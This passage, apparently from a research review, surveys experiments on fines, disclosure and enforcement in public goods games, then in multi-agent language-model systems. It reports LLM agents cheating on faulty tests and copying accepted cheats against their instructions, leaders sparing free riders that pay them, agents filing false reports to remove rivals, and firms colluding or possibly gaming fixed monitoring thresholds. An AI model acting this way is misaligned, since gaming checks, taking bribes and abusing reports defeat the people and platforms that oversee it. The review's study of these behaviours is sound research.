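*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested the effect of such errors on 339 students. Groups of three played for 50 rounds. In each round, a player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and every member received 0.5 tokens for each token contributed. In half of the treatments, the public record showed 10% of contributions as no contribution, and the players knew that this could happen. Some groups could not fine, some could fine a player 3 tokens for each token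 spent, which is the usual rate, and some could fine 6, with no limit on what the target could lose in a round.

| Average per player per round | Contribution | Tokens spent on fines | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record, no fines | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate record, usual fines | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Accurate record, strong fines | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Faulty record, no fines | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
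| Faulty record, usual fines | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| Faulty record, strong fines | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

When the record contained errors, fines at the usual rate raised contributions, but players who could fine earned about 3 tokens less per round than players who could not. This loss was not statistically significant in a comparison of group averages (p = 0.32), but it was in a regression. The evidence is clearer that errors in the record reduced earnings when players could fine at the usual rate (p = 0.02).

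Fines on members with a wrong record explain only a small part of the damage. From the averages Ambrus and Greiner report, one can estimate that about 80% of the usual fines in these groups still went to players who had kept their tokens, 12% to players whose contribution the record showed correctly, and only about 7% to players whose contribution it had missed.

These groups also never stopped fining, which was the larger problem. Their fines destroyed about 5.8 tokens per player per round, more than twice as many as with an accurate record, while the extra contributions were worth only 2.8. Players who were fined after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. This effect was weaker when the record had been wrong, perhaps because these players understood why the others had fined them.

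Strong fines did better, as the calculation above suggests. Contributions stayed high despite the errors, and earnings were about the same as without fines. But the groups had to keep punishing to achieve this, and each mistaken fine did twice the damage.

Ambrus and Greiner note that *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) independently reached a similar conclusion. It varied the amount of noise in shorter games and found that punishment can leave a group worse off when players can't be sure who contributed.

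Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups cooperated more and earned more when members voted on punishment, whether or not the record was accurate. They attribute most of this to less antisocial punishment. A vote can stop one angry member from fining a contributor, though it can't correct an error in a record that all the voters share.

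### Fines that the target does not see

Punishers need accurate information about contributions, but their targets may not need to see each fine. In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) had 132 people play the four-player game for the usual stakes, in groups that changed every round. In some sessions, players learned after each round how much the others had fined them, while in the rest they found out only after ten rounds.

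Players who could not see their fines contributed more, averaging 60% to 65% of their tokens, compared with 35% to 45% for players who could. They were also about 12 percentage points more likely to fine someone and earned 1.2 more tokens per round.

The gap in contributions may reflect differences between the two sets of players rather than an effect of hiding fines, since it was already there in the first round and only two sessions used visible fines. The safer conclusion is that people can respond to a fine they expect without seeing it. When fines were hidden, punishers could not have been trying to change a target's behavior in the next round, because the target would not know about the fine by then. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, which fits the "little morality" in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model.

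The threat of punishment still has to be real. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) reports an experiment in which sanctions failed to promote cooperation when they were unlikely to take effect and free riders often escaped. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Pathak's results, because their players did fine free riders, even though the fines were unobserved. In the four-player game, a fine of 15 deters a defector that gains 12 only if the defector expects to be fined more than 80% of the time.

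Secrecy may also encourage antisocial punishment. Earlier experiments showed that hiding who punished protects punishers from revenge, but it also protects antisocial punishers. Ambrus and Greiner cite a 2009 experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh in which players saw contributions accurately but had only noisy information about punishment. The players punished one another more, which reduced the group's efficiency.

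None of this applies to a simple Q-learner, which learns to avoid a fine only after receiving one. If all its fines arrived together after ten rounds, it would have trouble learning which actions had caused them.

### Agents that learn what their group punishes

A public record can also help agents work out which behavior to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use a record of punishments instead of contributions. It lists each chance an agent had to punish another, what the agent saw at the time, and whether it punished. Companies can share such a record while keeping their agents' rewards and strategies private. People could also add to it, for example by honking at a self-driving car.

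The method works as follows:

1. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would punish the behavior in front of it. The classifier learns from all the punishment decisions in the public record.
2. An agent that punishes where this probability is at least 0.5 receives an extra reward, α. If it punishes where the probability is lower, it loses β. If it does not punish, it receives no extra reward and no penalty. In the main experiments, β was twice α.
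3. The agent also learns from the ordinary rewards of the game, which include the harm it suffers when others punish it. It therefore learns to avoid what the group punishes.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, 16 agents eat and replant berries of three colors, and a color grows faster when it makes up more of the berries. The agents do best if they all plant one color, but half of them prefer red and half prefer green, and every agent would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

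In both worlds, an agent's color shows which kind of work it did last. In the berry world, an agent that has just eaten can also turn gray. Agents can fire a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon after takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

Groups using the method earned more in both worlds than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. In the berry world, the most common color made up more than half of all berries on average. The agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry world and more often in the other world, so the improvement came from whom they hit rather than from punishing less. They punished free riders and agents that planted the wrong color more often than agents doing the same work as the majority.

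When each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions the agent had observed itself, groups earned less than those with the full public record, but still more than ordinary learners. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that each agent had too few examples to learn the group's rule reliably.

The record has no independent standard of right and wrong, so the method reinforces whatever the agents happen to punish early. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Under the folk theorem, fines can also sustain harmful rules, and here agents can learn such a rule by chance.

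The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after the first 50 million steps. Without this freeze, earnings rose early and then fell. The classifiers may have lost the ability to recognize free riding once it became rare, a difficulty that Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents also had when defectors were scarce. Another possible reason is that the agents kept hitting cooperators at random while exploring, and the classifiers learned to treat this as the rule.

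The designers made the agents willing to punish by adding the extra reward, as in the other successful experiments with learning agents, so the method doesn't show that public information alone would do this. But unlike Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus, the extra reward didn't require the designers to define defection in advance.

### Disclosure among language-model agents

Baltaji and Varshney's *When Transparency Backfires* provides the most direct test of public information among language-model agents. It reports 4,320 games, each played for 15 rounds by five agents running on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every agent received 10 points a round, and each point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every member. One agent was the leader for the whole game, and only the leader could fine the others. Fining did not reduce the leader's own earnings, so the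 leader had no reason to leave punishment to someone else.

In some games, members could offer the leader private payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the member that sent it, but leaders in the Luna groups seldom did. When the leader's instructions mentioned only its own earnings, free riders that offered nothing were fined an average of 7.7 points, while those that offered a payment were fined 1.8. Leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first imposed smaller fines overall but were also more lenient toward free riders that offered a payment, with average fines of 2.3 points for those that offered nothing and 0.7 for those that offered a payment.

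Members chose whether to pay, so other differences between those who paid and those who did not may explain part of the gap. Allowing payments also lowered the earnings of Luna groups under all three sets of instructions. Members of the Haiku groups hardly ever offered payments, but their leaders often fined so much that the fines used up the gains from cooperation.

In half the games, the whole group saw each round's contributions, offers to the leader, responses and fines. In the other half, members saw only their own results. Disclosure changed what the other members knew, but the leader saw every contribution either way and could identify defectors without it.

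When all five agents made their own choices and could offer payments, disclosure significantly changed earnings in only two of six comparisons. It lowered them by 7% in Luna groups whose leader had no instructions about the group, and raised them by 9% in Haiku groups whose leader put the group first.

Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. These were the average results per round:

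| Model and leader's instructions | Group earnings, history hidden | Group earnings, history disclosed | Member contribution, hidden | Member contribution, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings only | 72.2 | 61.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Luna, own and group earnings | 66.7 | 58.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Luna, group first | 74.7 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Haiku, own earnings only | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
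| Haiku, own and group earnings | 60.2 | 56.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Haiku, group first | 61.5 | 56.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Disclosure lowered group earnings in all six comparisons, significantly in all but the third. A group with no contributions and no fines from the leader would have earned 50 points, so some of these groups kept little of the benefit of cooperation.

When members of the Luna groups could see a free rider paying the leader, they offered the leader far more themselves. Haiku members still offered almost nothing, but in two of the three Haiku comparisons they too contributed less once they could see the free rider. This looks like withdrawal, and some members cut their contributions even where the leader was punishing the free rider.

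The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure caused the harm, because members saw contributions, payments and fines together. A platform could avoid this harm by showing contributions only to the leader who punishes, but members would then have no way to check that the leader was punishing fairly.

Public information about contributions can help when it shows agents that others are cooperating. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared anonymous and public play in 108 public goods games. Each game had ten agents and lasted ten rounds. Up to two of the agents were scripts that always contributed everything, and the rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, all since overtaken by newer models. Agents saw only the group's average contribution in anonymous games, but saw each member's contribution in public ones. Agents could not fine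 each other in either version.

In Hu and colleagues' statistical model of the results, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round at baseline. Making play public cancelled the decline, as did adding one scripted contributor to an anonymous game.

The improvement seldom carried over to a new group. When each agent later played one more round with nine strangers, those that had played alongside scripted contributors gave no more than the rest. The only exception was agents running on GPT-4.1 that had played in public with two scripted contributors.

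These two experiments used different models and rules, so they can't establish when disclosure helps, but both are consistent with agents tending to copy what they see. Contributions rise when agents can see one permanent contributor and fall when they can see one permanent free rider.

### Cheating that spreads once others see it

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents copy one another, though the evidence comes from programming tasks instead of public goods games. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write code for a problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to pass particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Many agents could read a shared record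 of their teammates' submissions.

Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, while 2% of the others did.

To test the effect of a visible sanction, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. This reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied behavior they had just seen punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these attempts still cheated.

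The record may have encouraged cheating partly because it showed agents how to do it. No agent could pass the faulty test honestly, but the cheat worked. Agents in a public goods game don't need to be shown how to free ride, so seeing another agent do it may be less harmful. The agents in these experiments also lost nothing when a teammate cheated, so they had no stake in stopping it. Models differed, too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

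Open channels can also help agents resist cheating. Baltaji and Varshney describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which cheating spread through channels shared by a large group of AI agents. Honest agents used the same channels to detect the fraud, organize against it and enforce norms. But according to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheating lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

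Vaid's experiments suggest that the timing of a warning matters. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that copied an unlabeled cheat fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment with one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings reduced copying much less once the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

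## Enforcement rules for systems of AI agents

In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, so what a platform accepts or penalizes may influence agents more than what they tell one another. In several proposals from 2026, the platform punishes defectors under a fixed rule, while agents report offenders, vote on them or keep working. No agent has to spend tokens on a fine or stop contributing, which removes most of the second-order free-rider problem. But the platform needs evidence of who defected, and agents can corrupt that evidence.

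### Reports used as weapons

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that market products on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and boats that share a fishery. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and any agent could report another. Half the agents were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by prompting a model to win at all costs, in some versions with instructions to abuse the reporting system.

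Under the simplest rule, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. On social media and in the chatbot market, the further-trained bad agents made false reports about their competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where overfishing by others hurt them too, the same agents mostly reported real offenders. But agents prompted to win at all costs made so many false reports in the fishery that the system removed most agents within three rounds. Agents in these systems have an obvious motive for antisocial punishment that players in a public goods game lack, since removing a rival leaves more for the agent that reported it.

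Having a small language model check each report helped in nearly every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check could simply file another. Removing such agents stopped the repeated reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake. Ye and Steinhardt's preferred rule instead gives each agent a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected. When an agent reports another, its score is added to the target's suspicion total. The system checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3, and removes it if the checker finds a violation. The table follows an agent with no confirmed reports.

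| Rejected reports so far | Reliability score | Reports it must file to trigger a check | Confirmed reports needed to regain a score of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7 | 36 |

The rising penalty prevents an agent from building a good record to abuse it later. If each rejected report counted the same as a confirmed one, an agent could file 100 false reports among 300 and still end with a score of 2/3. With the rising penalty, it could file only 9.

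Penalties escalate only for false reporting. An agent that breaks a norm is excluded after one confirmed violation, with no milder penalty first. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future work consider two milder penalties, slowing an agent down and suspending it.

They scored each rule by comparing the share of bad agents it removed with the share of good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the results for the further-trained agents and for those with explicit instructions to abuse reports:

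| Rule | Social media, further-trained | Chatbots, further-trained | Fishery, further-trained | Social media, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove agents whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
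| Reliability score, no escalation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Removing agents for failed reports worked best against agents told to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance against the further-trained chatbots. Small differences between scores mean little, since in one combination the escalating rule averaged 3.93 over eight runs but 3.13 in a separate test with four.

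The experiment measures whether a rule removes the right agents, but not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. No agent tried to fool the checker, which would be an obvious target on a real platform. An agent with a low score could also return under a new name and start again with a score of 2/3.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) deals with new names by giving newcomers the lowest voting weight and no right to review others' work. Its protocol is for a shared knowledge base like the store of checked facts in the opening example. Agents vote on each entry without seeing the other votes until all are in. In a simulation with 100 agents, this secrecy raised precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) by more than 8 percentage points, the largest gain from any part of the protocol.

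Reporting also takes some effort, and Ye and Steinhardt note that many violations may go unreported when reporting is voluntary. This is a smaller version of the second-order free-rider problem. They suggest occasionally requiring each agent to review another at random, or giving a small bonus for confirmed reports.

### Returning what the defector took

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) tests a penalty that repairs the damage a defector causes. Language-model agents share a fishery with one greedy outsider, which empties it within two or three rounds. Social pressure does not prevent this. Allowing a majority vote to return the outsider's catch to the water immediately improves results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each. Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return works less well.

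*Social Priors* (2026) uses a fishery in which the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever the five agents leave doubles before the next month. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons every month indefinitely. Suppose four agents do so and the fifth, an outsider, takes 40 tons, leaving 20 in the lake.

| Response | Fish at the start of the next month | Outsider's gain from its catch |
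|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Fine equal to the value of 40 tons | 40 | 0 |
| Ejection | 40 | 40 |
| Catch returned after the stock doubles | 80 | 0 |
| Catch returned at once | 100 | 0 |

A fine takes away the outsider's profit but doesn't replace the fish. Ejecting the outsider prevents another raid, but the remaining agents must fish less until the depleted lake recovers. If the fish are returned late, the lake loses a month of growth from them.

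Restitution also compares well with fines in the four-player public goods game. The earlier fine of 15 tokens left the group with 96. If the system took the 15 tokens and shared them among the three contributors, all four players would have 29 and the group 116. If it moved the defector's 20 tokens into the pool instead, everyone would earn 32, for a total of 128. Restitution works only if the defector still has what it took; a platform cannot, for example, return computing time that an agent has already used.

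Restitution alone is a weak deterrent because a defector loses nothing by trying. If the system catches four defections in five, a defector still gains 2.4 tokens per round on average, and the system would have to take 3 more tokens each time it caught one to cancel that gain. Courts face the same problem, and a LawAI commentary gives it as the core reason for punitive damages, since making offenders pay only for the harm they caused tends to deter too little. Restitution alone suits a defector that no penalty would deter, because it protects the fish whether or not the defector changes its behavior.

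A majority could also abuse the vote by confiscating an honest agent's catch, and it could gain from this because the fish go back into the lake, where everyone can later catch them. The test had only one adversary, so it does not show what happens when adversaries control the vote. A group may also vote against a member for reasons other than misconduct. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a lake that can feed only four, and a ballot proposes permanently removing one of them, Alex, without accusing Alex of anything.

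Fines can become more severe when their proceeds are shared out. In simulations of a shared resource by Zosh and colleagues, a planner that could not redistribute fines settled on penalties that rose with repeated offenses, provided that agents drew on similar past situations to make decisions. A planner that could redistribute fines chose draconian penalties, perhaps because the group as a whole loses nothing when fines are returned to it.

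### Penalties that rise in steps

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) enforce a rule against collusion between two firms run by language models. Each firm decides how much of two products to make. If each specializes in one product, both can charge more, at their customers' expense. The rule targets the firms' cooperation with each other, and the shared good it protects is a competitive market.

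The rule takes the form of a "governance graph", a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A program called the Oracle compares production and market shares with fixed thresholds. When they suggest collusion, a second program, the Controller, changes the firm's status and records the reason in a log that nobody can edit. Penalties rise as follows:

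1. The firm receives a public warning.
2. It pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. It may not produce anything for a set number of rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to good standing by behaving well. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers the fine by one step. Each round, both firms receive a notice stating their current status, the penalties and how to recover.

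The penalties deter collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is the expected loss from it and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 in a round by competing and $1,200 by colluding. The lowest fine is then $420, which deters collusion if the firm expects to be fined at least 48% of the time. For the highest fine, the threshold is 17%. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes checking before deployment that the penalties exceed what agents gain by breaking the rules.

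Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. With no rule, 50% of the markets ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt lowered this only to 44%. The governance graph lowered it to 5.6%, and average collusion fell for every model and every pair.

The threat alone did not achieve this, since enforcement was necessary in 81 of the 90 markets, with a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The notices may also have helped, because they gave firms regular feedback that the written ban did not. A condition with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

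Another reason for doubt is that the Oracle monitored specialization and concentrated market shares, which were also the measures of success. Firms might have learned to satisfy these measures while keeping prices high. Total profits fell from about $79,800 to $66,800, but part of the drop came from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

Suspending a firm is a dangerous last step in a two-firm market because it gives the other firm a monopoly. The Controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated a similar problem in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, where a group had to fight a series of enemies together. Members that refused to fight lost their share of the captured weapons, which made the whole group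 weaker. Fixed-length exclusions worked badly when they were very short or very long. Groups survived best when each repeated offense lengthened the exclusion by one level of the game.

### A fixed rule against voluntary fines

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares an adapted governance graph with voluntary fines. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it received of a good it needed. Agents traded with their neighbors for 200 rounds and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. After round 50, the researchers began adding scripted "trolls" that always cheated, until 16 of the 34 agents were trolls.

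In the top-down version, a program watched for cheating and inactivity. It issued warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension. In the voluntary version, any agent could anonymously fine another at the usual 1-to-3 rate. The totals are points per honest agent over the whole run.

| Arrangement | Before any trolls | With 16 trolls | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
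| Agents choose new trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Top-down warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary fines | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of voluntary fines to second-order free riding, in which agents leave the fining to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents would then have earned about as much as with communication alone. They earned 2.6 points less per round, even before any trolls arrived. At that rate of fines, they would have lost this much by spending an average of 0.65 points a round fining one another. Fear of fines may also have discouraged trade.

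Top-down enforcement avoided that loss. Its advantage over communication alone appeared only as the number of trolls grew, and reached 13% in the last 50 rounds. The trolls were scripted, so fines could not deter them, and the benefit probably came from suspending them.

Agents rarely used the court. An accuser lost 1 point for filing a complaint and 2 more if it failed. A convicted trader lost 5 points, 3 of which went to the victim. Taking points from accusers discourages both false complaints and legitimate ones from victims.

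Each arrangement was run only once, so the ranking of arrangements with similar results is uncertain. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple trolls in the mediated market with language-model trolls instructed to do harm, the first version of the new trolls raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, and the most harmful of six versions lowered them by 13%. Both changes are larger than the 7% advantage of top-down enforcement over communication alone, but smaller than the 43% by which voluntary fines fell below communication alone.

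### Contracts and mediators instead of penalties

The success of mediation in this market raises the question of whether agents need punishment at all. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four alternatives in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and told every agent to maximize its own points. Their scale runs from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates.

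| Arrangement | Share of the gains from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 7% |
| Same partners for several rounds | 59% |
| New partners, with a record of their past moves | 32% |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their partners' moves | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Under repetition and reputation, agents could respond to a defector only by defecting themselves, so these figures show how well withdrawing cooperation works for recent models. Adding the context that the standing rule relies on did not help. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the highest-earning models, the share rose to at least 99% for repetition, mediators and contracts.

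A contract is close to a targeted sanction agreed in advance. In the three-player game, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute, while a lone defector earns 2 and the others earn 1 each. If the players sign a contract requiring a defector to pay 0.3 to each of the others, a lone defector earns 1.4, less than it would by contributing, and the others earn 1.3 each. The others keep contributing, and the payment doesn't reduce the group's total earnings. The same payment could be called a reward for contributors, since they receive what the defector is fined.

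A mediator makes moves for the agents that delegate to it. It can announce that it will cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. The mediator then withdraws cooperation under a public rule, like the automatic cap in Ozono and colleagues' experiment, so no one can mistake its defection for greed.

Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games but did worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's market. One reason is that the market's agents traded well without contracts. They completed 12,563 trades with communication alone, but only 2,717 with contracts, which took several steps to arrange. Agents breached about a fifth of the contracts that came due. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, by contrast, agents mostly defected unless something changed their incentives, and the system made contract payments automatically.

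Contracts and mediators also depend on consent. The greedy outsider in the fishery would gain nothing by signing a contract to fish less, and if a mediator defected whenever one agent stayed out, that agent could ruin cooperation for the rest. A majority vote to return the catch does not need the outsider's agreement. Contracts and mediators therefore suit agents that can see the benefit of a deal, but a platform still needs a way to handle agents that refuse.

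### Agents that ignore penalties, and their owners

Some agents do not respond to punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in a simulated society and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The agent could read about its sanctions, but its instructions and assigned character stayed the same.

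Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know that it has been punished. Johnson proposes that the system itself restrict what the agent can do. The protocol also treats a broken agent differently from a hostile one, which matters when a bug can look like free riding. But the simulation never triggered any of the protocol's sanctions, so they remain untested.

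*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists penalties that work even if an agent does not try to avoid losses. A platform can reject an agent's output, make it retry under stricter limits, or suspend it. The paper suggests harsher penalties when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger, which limits the harm from an accusation with weak evidence.

If an agent has an owner, the owner pays its fines. Fines can then work even when the agent ignores them, because the owner can rewrite its instructions or replace the model. But the owner must notice the loss and be unable to avoid it by registering the agent under a new name. A deposit that the platform keeps after a violation would meet both conditions, though it would also make joining harder for honest newcomers. *Guardrails Between Agents* also places responsibility on those who run agents. In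 one of its studies, an operator rather than an agent was behind the cheating, and courts, contracts and liability apply to the organizations that run agents.

### Standards for a penalty, and use in practice

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should test whole institutions, including whether sanctions are interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than rely on more punishment alone.

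The proposals meet these standards unevenly. The governance graph is the easiest to interpret, since firms receive notices of their current status and how to recover. Restitution is proportional because the agent gives back only what it took. Ye and Steinhardt's rule does worst on proportion and reversibility, since an agent can lose all its later rewards after a single misleading post and has no way to recover.

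A rule's legitimacy depends on who writes it and who can change it. A leader who accepts payments, as in Baltaji and Varshney's games, can spare one free rider at a time, but whoever controls a threshold or a checking model can spare or punish every agent on the platform. A public log makes changes to the threshold or model visible, but someone must have the power to reverse them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) includes accountable authority and human direction among its seven principles, and proposes testing matched groups of agents under different rules.

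None of these works reports using its penalties on a live platform where agents have different owners. Johnson's protocol has a partial open-source implementation, and Törnberg uses MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, to illustrate how a platform could build in such rules. All the measured effects come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the norms, chose the adversaries and fixed the number of agents.
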